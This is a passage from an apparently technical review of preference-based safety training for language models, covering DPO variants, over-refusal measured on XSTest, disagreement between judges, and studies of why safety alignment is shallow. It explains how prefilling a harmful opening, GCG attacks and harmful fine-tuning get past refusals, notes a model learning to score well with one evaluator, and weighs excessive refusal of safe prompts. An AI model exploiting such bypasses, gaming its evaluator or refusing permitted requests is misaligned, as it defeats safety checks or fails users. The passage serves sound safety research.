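An annotator judging helpfulness would prefer the detailed answer, which starts out less likely than the vague one. In that case, the probability of refusal rises slightly, to 0.205, then falls once the detailed answer has overtaken the vague one. With enough training, the preferred answer always becomes the likelier of the two, so refusals eventually decline whichever harmful answer the annotator chose.

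In a real network, all responses share parameters, so the effect can differ from this calculation in either direction. For example, if the milder answer includes a warning, training might make the model more likely to give warnings, and so more likely to refuse. But when Razin and colleagues trained two models only on pairs of non-refusals, both models refused less often. A general-purpose reward model had chosen the preferred responses in those pairs, however, and a safety judge might have chosen differently.

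### Keeping the pair to reduce harm

Average harm can fall even when a model refuses less often. In the example, a preference for the vague answer raises the chance of a harmful answer from 80% to 88%, but cuts the chance of a detailed one from 30% to 7%. If the detailed answer is five times as harmful as the vague one, average harm falls by 43%. It would stay the same if the detailed answer were about 1.34 times as harmful.

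Whether to keep a pair depends on how much the two responses differ in severity. The severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF would let a developer keep pairs that contrast a severe response with a minor one and drop pairs whose responses have the same level. Annotators for that dataset usually had to choose a safer response even when the levels matched, so many of the safer-than labels may reflect only a slight difference in harm. However, the levels are so broad that the filter would also discard some pairs of "moderate" responses that differ greatly in harm.

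Severity could also enter the loss. Kim and colleagues and *BSO* use yes-or-no safety labels, but a developer could replace them with a score $s$ that runs from 0 for safe to 3 for severe. The best gap for the finite penalty would become

$$\beta g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - C\,(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. Suppose they find a severe response more helpful than a minor one nine times in ten, and that $C = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The best gap is then about 38 in favour of the minor response. With yes-or-no labels, it would be about 22 in favour of the severe one.

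This corrects the order, but the minor response still carries no penalty of its own. Its score of 1 cancels against one of the severe response's three points, just as $k$ did. If the prompt has no other pairs, the model learns to prefer minor harm to severe harm but does not learn to avoid both.

### Discarding the pair

Arif and colleagues drop pairs whose preferred response is too risky, on the grounds that they give weak or misleading signals and can destabilise training. The drawback is how unevenly this filter affects the data. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $q$ and the two responses are independent, both are unsafe with probability $(1-q)^2$:

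| Share of safe responses | Both-unsafe pairs | Mixed pairs | Both-safe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe removes the largest share of data from the prompts that the model least often answers safely. It removes 64% of the pairs for a prompt that the model answers safely one time in five, but only 1% for a prompt that it answers safely nine times in ten.

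Sampling more responses raises the chance that at least one is safe. If each response has a 20% chance of being safe, four samples include a safe one 59% of the time, and ten do 89% of the time. At 5%, ten samples include one only 40% of the time. One safe response can also appear in several pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes matching one preferred response with up to two rejected ones when candidate responses had tied scores.

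### What happened when researchers discarded the pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe, using the dataset that Dai and colleagues collected for Safe RLHF. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise, so pairs of unsafe responses trained the model to favour the less harmful one.

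The researchers started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's instructions. For some runs, they first fine-tuned it further on the dataset's safe responses. They then trained with DPO, first removing the both-unsafe pairs and then also the both-safe pairs, which left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Separate reward and cost models scored the results. Helpfulness is measured relative to the model Dai and colleagues released, and a lower average cost means less harm.

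| Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, on Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without both-unsafe pairs | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, with mixed pairs only | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
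| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

Removing the both-unsafe pairs raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46. The gain in safety is expected from the three-response example, since these pairs had been making some harmful answers more likely. Helpfulness probably rose because the safer of two harmful responses is often the less informative one, so these pairs had also been teaching the model to prefer less informative text.

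Removing the both-safe pairs as well brought the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. Mixed pairs teach a model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one, but they don't teach it which of several safe responses is most useful, as both-safe pairs do.

Xu and colleagues give no error margins for this experiment, and each filter changed the amount of data as well as its content. They also did not test pairs of unsafe responses ranked by helpfulness, as SafeDPO would rank them if it kept them.

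Keeping both-unsafe pairs can also do less damage than it did here. Kim and colleagues' DPO model trained on harmlessness preferences with a margin of 10 came within about three points of SafeDPO's harmless ratio, although its data included both-unsafe pairs. The margin keeps the weight on mixed pairs high while the weight on both-unsafe pairs falls, which may have limited the damage.

Discarding the both-unsafe pairs made PPO less safe, the opposite of its effect on DPO. PPO's safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6%, while its helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 5.88. Xu and colleagues suggest that helpfulness rose because the reward model became better at recognising fine differences in it. They do not explain the fall in safety, but a likely reason is that PPO uses the pairs only to fit its reward model. A reward model that has learned to tell a bad response from a worse one can guide PPO away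 from harm step by step, even when the current responses are all unsafe.

Without pairs in which both responses were unsafe or both were safe, the helpfulness score of the model trained with PPO fell sharply to −8.04. The reward model had learned only about safety, and the language model often refused to answer.

Iterative DPO avoids much of the problem by training on new pairs in each round. The current model writes responses, a learned reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. As the model becomes safer, pairs in which both responses are unsafe become rare. The safety rate was 86.7% after the first round, so about 2% of independently drawn pairs would contain two unsafe responses if every prompt were equally difficult. The method eventually matched PPO on safety, but its helpfulness stayed near −3.

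### Adding a safe third response

A developer can also keep both harmful responses and add a safe one, which turns one both-unsafe pair into two mixed pairs. In the three-response example, suppose training ranks the refusal above each harmful answer, and each comparison raises the refusal's logit by 1 and lowers the harmful answer's by 1. The refusal's logit then rises by 2 in total, and its probability becomes 0.83, with 0.10 for the vague answer and 0.06 for the detailed one.

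Adding the original pair, with the vague answer preferred, changes these figures to 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. The model gives detailed answers less often, but harmful answers overall rise from 17% to 27%. Even when the data includes a safe response, a developer has to decide whether the difference in severity justifies keeping the both-unsafe pair.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable safe response. Li and colleagues found that human-written refusals can make a model refuse too often. A refusal is also not always the best safe response. When a user asks for help reading their sister's diary, suggesting that they talk to her would be more useful.

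Revising one of the harmful responses is another way to obtain a safe one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4 Turbo improve a model's response while changing as little as possible, then used the revision as the preferred response. For comparison, they also had it write a response from scratch. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of 32,000 pairs and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. With ordinary DPO, the best version trained on revisions scored 0.55 percentage points above the original model, while the best version trained on responses written from scratch scored 5.00 points below it.

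This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a model trained on pairs written by two different models can learn style instead of safety. When one response is a careful revision of the other, the two differ mainly in safety.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues revised responses for clarity, correctness and engagement, so their results do not show that revision makes models safer. They mention earlier work in which Bai and colleagues prompted a model to make its answers safer according to written principles. A minimal revision of a harmful answer may still be harmful, so it would need its own safety label. The revision also shares much of its wording with the original, which could increase the risk of likelihood displacement.

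### Lowering both responses with KTO

Training can also judge each response separately. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss on this idea. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - \ell_\theta(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

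As before, $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to $y$. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy. Sampling new responses to measure it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero.

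If a developer uses safety labels to decide which responses are undesirable, both responses in an unsafe pair count as undesirable, and training lowers the probability of each. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt: two harmful answers and a refusal with probability 0.20. Lowering both harmful answers' logits by 1 raises the refusal's probability to 0.40, even though the refusal is not in the training data.

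The strength with which training pushes down an undesirable response is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,[1 - \sigma(u)]$, where $u = \beta\,[z_0 - \ell_\theta(y)]$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at zero, this factor starts at 0.25 and falls to about 0.007 when the log-ratio reaches −50. It also shrinks if the response becomes much more likely than before training, whereas the push in NPO, the unlearning loss used in DOOR, grows stronger. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in ignoring such examples, because many could be mislabelled. In safety training, however, this could leave a harmful response largely uncorrected as it becomes common.

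KTO can also work with very few desirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses in their data for Llama-7B, raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs. GPT-4 judged the models on general quality. Data from prompts that a model usually answers harmfully would have a similar imbalance. If 20% of responses are safe, their usual advice implies a $\lambda_D$ between 4 and 6 when $\lambda_U$ is 1. For tasks such as preventing toxicity, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight than the desirable ones, which here means a $\lambda_D$ below 4.

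KTO's advantage depends on where the labels come from. When Ethayarajh and colleagues convert preference pairs, they label every preferred response desirable and every dispreferred one undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. In a pair where both responses are unsafe, this would label a harmful response desirable and remove that advantage.

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) used the same conversion on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained Falcon 11B with several losses and tested it on about 14,000 dangerous prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The original model gave safe responses 64.42% of the time, compared with 99.30% after DPO and 98.67% after KTO. On prompts designed to break through a model's defences, attacks succeeded 1.04% of the time after DPO and 1.11% after KTO. KTO can therefore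 work about as well as DPO for safety, although Wachi and colleagues had found it much worse in the safety step of SACPO. Because KTO's labels came from the order of each pair, these results do not show whether absolute safety labels would have helped.

KTO's main weakness with both-unsafe pairs is that it lowers the probability of both responses without determining what replaces them. In the example, the refusal is the only other response, but a real model can move the probability to a third harmful answer or to meaningless text. The reference point $z_0$ does not prevent this, because training treats it as a constant and uses it only to adjust the strength of each update. Training therefore still needs safe examples, including ones for other prompts.

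### Lowering both but keeping their order

KTO treats mildly and severely unsafe responses as equally undesirable. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), also from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, can make both responses less likely while still distinguishing between them. They developed it because a preference triple does not show whether the preferred response is good. If a model's responses usually score 9 out of 10, training it towards preferred responses that score 8 could make it worse. Similarly, when both responses in a pair are unsafe, training towards the preferred one could make a model that usually writes safer responses less safe.

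The "down" version of APO has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

The first term falls when the preferred response becomes less likely, and the second rewards a wider gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses. At the start of training, the two terms' effects on the preferred response cancel exactly, so training lowers only the dispreferred response's likelihood. Once a gap has opened, training lowers the preferred response's likelihood too. If training could adjust the two log-ratios independently, the preferred response's log-ratio would fall about half as far as the dispreferred response's.

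If training lowers the vague answer's logit by 1 and the detailed answer's by 2, the probabilities become 0.47 for the refusal, 0.43 for the vague answer and 0.10 for the detailed one. DPO produced the same figures from the mixed pair of refusal and detailed answer, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In this simple case, APO-down gets the benefit of a comparison with a refusal even though neither response in its pair is a refusal.

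Another version, APO-zero, makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared both versions with DPO on four sets of pairs. The table shows the change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MixEval-Hard score, in percentage points, averaged over 18 passes through the data.

| Source of the preferred responses | Compared with the model's usual responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
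|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various models, mostly weaker ones | Generally worse | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| The model itself, chosen by a judge | Slightly better | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | Generally better | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| New responses by GPT-4 Turbo | Generally better | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

APO-down was the best of the three when the preferred responses were poor and by far the worst when they were good. Using it on a whole safety dataset would be risky, because it would also make the safe responses in mixed pairs less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the version for each pair, using a reward model to judge quality. The choice could instead be based directly on safety labels, with APO-down for pairs in which both responses are unsafe and APO-zero or DPO for the rest. The APO experiments measured general ability, so whether this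 combination makes a model safer remains untested.

### Requiring refusals directly

A more direct approach is to set a minimum probability for refusing. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, keep a model close to a helpful but unsafe reference on ordinary instructions, subject to two constraints:

$$\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ for every unsafe prompt}, \qquad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \;\text{ for every safe prompt}$$

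Here $y_r$ is a refusal, $\varepsilon_U$ is the lowest acceptable probability of refusing an unsafe prompt, and $\varepsilon_H$ is the highest acceptable probability of refusing a safe one. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that prompt's constraint. Good behaviour on easy prompts therefore cannot offset failures on difficult ones, whereas it could under a limit on the average. Since some constraints may be too strict or based on mistaken labels, another version lets training relax individual constraints in exchange for a penalty.

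This method uses only the prompt from a pair in which both responses are unsafe, and the refusal is the only safe response the developer needs. Hounie and colleagues report that constraints on individual prompts reduced the worst violations in small language models while largely preserving performance.

However, only refusals count towards the required minimum on prompts labelled unsafe. A useful and harmless answer does not count, so the model could meet its constraint by refusing to discuss the diary when it could have suggested talking to the sister. The method also does not distinguish between vague and detailed harmful answers, a difference that matters whenever the model fails to refuse.

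## How the trained models behave on new prompts

Requiring a minimum refusal rate helps prevent harmful answers, but a model that refuses too readily also fails its users. XSTest measures this over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Its other 200 prompts are unsafe.

### Over-refusal after safety training

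Kim and colleagues ran XSTest on SafeDPO and six other models. They used GPT-5.1 to classify the responses, counting both full and partial refusals of a safe prompt as over-refusal.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless ratio on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
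| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses but refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, whereas P-SACPO refused 3 safe prompts and gave 31 unsafe responses.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and the rest are as easy to misread as XSTest's safe prompts. Over 10,000 requests, SafeDPO would avoid about 16 harmful responses but add about 1,100 refusals, or roughly 70 for each harmful response avoided. Most real requests sound less alarming than XSTest's, so the actual ratio is probably lower.

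The perfect score on unsafe prompts also doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that fails 1.5% of the time would pass all 200 prompts about one time in twenty, and SafeDPO gave unsafe responses to about 3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts.

### Does the hard constraint cause the caution?

Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO's over-refusal as consistent with its hard constraint. Under that constraint, the best policy never gives an unsafe response, so the model may refuse a harmless prompt that looks like a harmful one. Methods that limit average harm allow a small chance of an unsafe response, which could make the models they train less cautious.

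In theory, the constraint rules out only unsafe responses, even when the prompt sounds alarming. Advice about a video game is safe, so the constraint does not change the odds of the model giving it rather than refusing. A model that refuses has generalised badly from its training pairs, perhaps by learning to refuse prompts containing words such as "kill".

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. DPO on harmlessness, which sets no limit on average harm, had an over-refusal rate of only 4%. But SafeDPO also had a safety margin of 10, which makes mixed pairs keep influencing training long after the model has learned them. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on XSTest only with this margin. Without a margin, SafeDPO was still about as safe as Safe RLHF on their main test. Running that version on XSTest would show how much of the over-refusal comes from the margin.

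Results from Kumar and colleagues also count against the explanation. They trained three models with ordinary DPO on mixed pairs only, always preferring the safe response, as the hard constraint does. Average over-refusal on XSTest was between 0% and 1.6%, so ranking every safe response above every unsafe one does not by itself make a model refuse harmless requests. The constraint could still contribute to over-refusal, because these models were less safe than SafeDPO and started from different base models.

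The training recipe and the starting model may matter more than the loss. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, ordinary DPO produced an average over-refusal rate of 25.3% on the same test.

### How helpfulness depends on the judge

The cost of safety training is hard to measure because judges disagree about what counts as helpful. Kim and colleagues' human raters, who found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally safe and equally helpful, also rated the SFT model that both started from. They judged only 43% of its responses safe but found it by far the most helpful, whereas the automatic judges ranked it last of the models shown here:

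| Judge of helpfulness | SFT model | DPO on helpfulness | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (share of responses rated helpful) | 86.8% | – | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Main reward model (SFT = 0, DPO on helpfulness = 10) | 0 | 10 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4 (score out of 10) | 4.25 | 4.32 | 7.68 | 8.14 |
| Reward model resembling Safe RLHF's own (0 to 10) | 0.19 | 4.85 | 10 | 1.35 |

The fall from 86.8% to about 50% is mainly due to how Kim and colleagues defined helpfulness for the raters, whom they told to ignore safety. If a user asked how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, the raters had to rate instructions as helpful and advice on managing frustration as unhelpful. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators often labelled responses like that advice helpful. The fall therefore mostly reflects the refusal of harmful requests and is poor evidence that the models became less useful for harmless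 ones.

GPT-4 made the opposite judgement. For helpfulness, it gave a list of scams a score of 1 or 2 and gave a reply suggesting legal ways to make money at least 8. Its scores also changed with the wording of its instructions. One response to a question about insulting a "frenemy" without being noticed scored 4, 7 and 2 under three sets of instructions.

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare responses only where both were safe. SafeDPO's win rate against DPO on helpfulness fell from 84.5% to 62.1%, which means that much of its original lead came from the judge penalising harmful answers. The remaining prompts are those the helpfulness model happened to answer safely, so they are not a random sample.

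In the last row of the table, Safe RLHF gets the maximum score from a reward model with nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the one that guided its training. It has no such lead under the main reward model or GPT-4. Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF learned to score well with one particular evaluator. The human ratings support this conclusion but not GPT-4's preference for SafeDPO, since people found the two models almost equally helpful.

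### Safety training and the first few tokens

People can also get past a model's refusals by altering a harmful request or the start of the model's response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave an influential explanation of why this works in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their base models and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

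The first tokens of a response matter because a model tends to continue as it has begun. When Qi and colleagues started base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Training can therefore make a model appear safe just by teaching it to open with a refusal. When they started chat models' responses with harmful text, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

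DPO's loss allows the same shortcut, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens and the loss depends only on the total. Suppose the reference policy opens its response with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I", the start of a refusal, 10% of the time. If training raises "I" to almost 100% and cuts "Sure" to one in a million, the gap between the two responses grows by

$$\log\frac{1}{0.1} - \log\frac{10^{-6}}{0.9} \approx 2.3 + 13.7 = 16$$

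With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although no probability after the first token has changed.

DPO can also affect more than the opening of a response. The rejected response contains harmful text after a harmful opening, and training lowers the probability of those later tokens. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, which rarely begin harmfully once it has learned to refuse, so it gets little training on what follows a harmful opening.

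Kumar and colleagues measured the depth of the change for DPO. For each token of a rejected response, they calculated how much training had lowered its log-probability:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

After ordinary DPO, the natural-log probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 fell by an average of 3.3 across three models, which makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely. The change clearly extended beyond the opening of the response. Yet attacks that started the response with harmful text still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time. Making one harmful text unlikely does not ensure a refusal, because the model can continue with different harmful words.

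To remedy shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, as DOOR also does. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established weakness of current models. Its method also intervenes early in the response, but it replaces the fragile refusal with an assessment of the request, followed by a decision that controls the rest of the response. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and the difference peaks near the decision.

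### Training on easy pairs before hard ones

Kumar and colleagues tried to make DPO more robust by changing the order of the pairs. Their method, Staged-Competence, is a form of curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones. To score a pair, the untrained model writes its own response $\hat{y}$, and a small encoder turns all three responses into vectors $e$:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

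A high score means that the model's response already resembles the safe one, so the pair is easy. Training has three stages, which use the easiest third of the pairs, then the middle third, then the hardest. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference policy.

The researchers started from three models that other developers had stripped of their built-in refusals. They used three public sets of harmful prompts and five kinds of attack, and averaged the results over three training runs.

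| Model | Harmful responses, before training | Harmful responses, DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 8.8% |
| Average | 84.9% | 23.5% | 9.9% | 37.4% | 20.9% |

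Compared with ordinary DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the rate of harmful responses by 13.6 percentage points and attack success by 16.5 points. Over-refusal stayed between 0% and 1.1%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, which may explain why attacks that begin the response with harmful text worked less often.

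Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler curricula, which help to show where the gain comes from:

| Order of the pairs | New reference after each stage? | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random (ordinary DPO) | No | 23.5% |
| Fixed, from easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Gradually widening pool | No | 13.9% |
| Three stages, widening pool within each (Staged-Competence) | Yes | 9.9% |

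The widening pool is the most effective single change, but it alters more than the order. At step $t$ of $T$, the pool contains roughly the easiest $\sqrt{t/T}$ of the pairs. A pair at rank $d$, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, joins the pool when $t/T$ reaches $d^2$. Compared with uniform sampling, training then draws it

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1 - d)$$

times as often. The easiest pairs appear twice as often as usual and the hardest hardly at all. Some hard pairs may be mislabelled or unclear, so part of the benefit could come from seeing them less. Drawing pairs in random order but with these same frequencies would separate the two effects.

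Changing the reference policy also resets both log-ratios to zero, so each pair's weight goes back to 0.5 and the training updates return to full strength. The final gap between safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as wide as after ordinary DPO. A longer run of ordinary DPO, or one with a different $\beta$, might therefore have closed part of the difference, but Kumar and colleagues kept the settings fixed for all methods.

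### Kinds of harm that were rare in training

Ordinary DPO worked worst on kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts into categories. The rare categories, each with less than 5% of the training data, together made up 39% of the test prompts. After DPO, 29.7% of responses in these categories were harmful, compared with 16.5% in the common ones. The rate was 36.2% for fraud, which made up 2.5% of the training prompts, and 7.1% for hate, harassment and violence, which made up 27.4%.

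Staged-Competence reduced the rates by 75% in the rare categories, to 7.5%, and by 73% in the common ones, to 4.4%. Because these relative reductions are almost equal, the method seems to make the model safer overall without particularly improving how it handles unfamiliar harms. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain was largest where training data was scarce, which is true in percentage points.

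The choice of data made a bigger difference than the curriculum. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses 22.2% of the time after ordinary DPO on about 7,400 filtered pairs, and 72.2% of the time after DPO on 36,293 pairs built from BeaverTails labels. The Staged-Competence curriculum lowered the BeaverTails rate only to 65.6%. The BeaverTails figures come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the datasets.

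Models that kept their original safety training had much less room to improve. For these models, ordinary DPO left at most 6.7% of responses harmful on any of the three test sets, and the curriculum lowered that rate by at most 2.9 percentage points.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with methods that steer a model's internal activations. DPO transferred best between kinds of harm, especially from one domain to general safety, and it improved steadily with more data. One steering method, Flow, could match or beat DPO on small, high-quality datasets. DPO-trained models could become less safe after later fine-tuning on harmless data.

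The type of attack matters when comparing results. Alami and colleagues report that DPO cut attack success on Falcon 11B from 45.6% to 1.0%, compared with the 37.4% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. But Alami and colleagues used a fixed set of attack prompts, while three of Kumar and colleagues' five attacks adapted to each trained model. Alami and colleagues also did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of the apparent robustness could be over-refusal.

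### Overfitting to one response in a pair

Poor results on new prompts can also mean that a model has memorised its training responses without learning what makes one safer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trace this to pairs in which the model understands one response better than the other. They measure understanding by mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over a response:

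$$I(x, y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Zhao and colleagues split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into a half where the two responses had similar scores and a half where the scores were very different. The score measures how predictable the prompt makes the text, which is narrower than understanding. DPO on the unbalanced half produced a wider gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses but a less safe model. For Mistral-7B, the difference in safety was 1.28 points on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts. These differences amount to about four and eight prompts, so the evidence for their explanation is weak.

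Their method, Balanced DPO (B-DPO), multiplies the two log-ratios in the loss by different weights:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x, y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x, y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x, y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\, I(x, y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x, y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x, y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, then with $\alpha$ at the recommended 1.5 their weights are about 0.52 and 1.48, so training pushes less on the response that the model already finds predictable. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update close to that of DPO. Unequal weights break DPO's derivation because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so support for the method comes from its results.

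The next table shows the share of safe responses to direct harmful requests (StrongREJECT) and under the automated GCG attack:

| Training | Qwen2-7B, direct | Qwen2-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, GCG | Vicuna-7B, direct | Vicuna-7B, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 77.0% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 93.5% | 70.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% | 90.5% |
| SafeDPO | 86.5% | 90.9% | 72.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
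| B-DPO | 92.0% | 98.6% | 73.5% | 81.8% | 85.6% | 90.9% |

DPO made all three models safer on direct requests, but it made Qwen2 and Mistral less robust to GCG. SafeDPO did worse than DPO under this attack on every model. Testing only direct requests would have missed both effects. However, the attacks came from just 25 examples, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The comparison is also a limited test of SafeDPO. For unsafe requests, Zhao and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one, so SafeDPO's swap had little or nothing to change, and its results mainly show the effect of the margin. The researchers also left out XSTest's safe prompts, which test for over-refusal, so B-DPO's gains could include more over-refusal.

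### What DPO changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO changes the internals of GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters. They trained it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Part of each layer in such a model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own vector $v_i$ to the model's running representation of the text, scaled by an activation $m_i$ that depends on the input $h$:

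$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h)\, v_i$$

Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors, but small shifts elsewhere in the network altered the neurons' input, so they activated less. When the researchers made seven of the neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, which showed that DPO had taught the model to bypass its ability to write toxic text without removing that ability.

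A later test supports the bypass but shows that these neurons play a smaller part. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024) took four models before DPO and set each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the MLP neurons.

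Yang and colleagues then changed every neuron that DPO had moved away from toxicity, including those that counteract toxic text. This lowered toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and produced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The selection covers only about half of all neurons and leaves out those that DPO moved toward toxicity, which is probably why the change could reduce toxicity more than DPO.

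If the harmful ability remains in the model, later training can quickly bring back the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. That model had received a different kind of safety training, and the two studies of neurons examined toxic text, not refusals, so the link is plausible but indirect.

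### Larger models, reinforcement learning and agents

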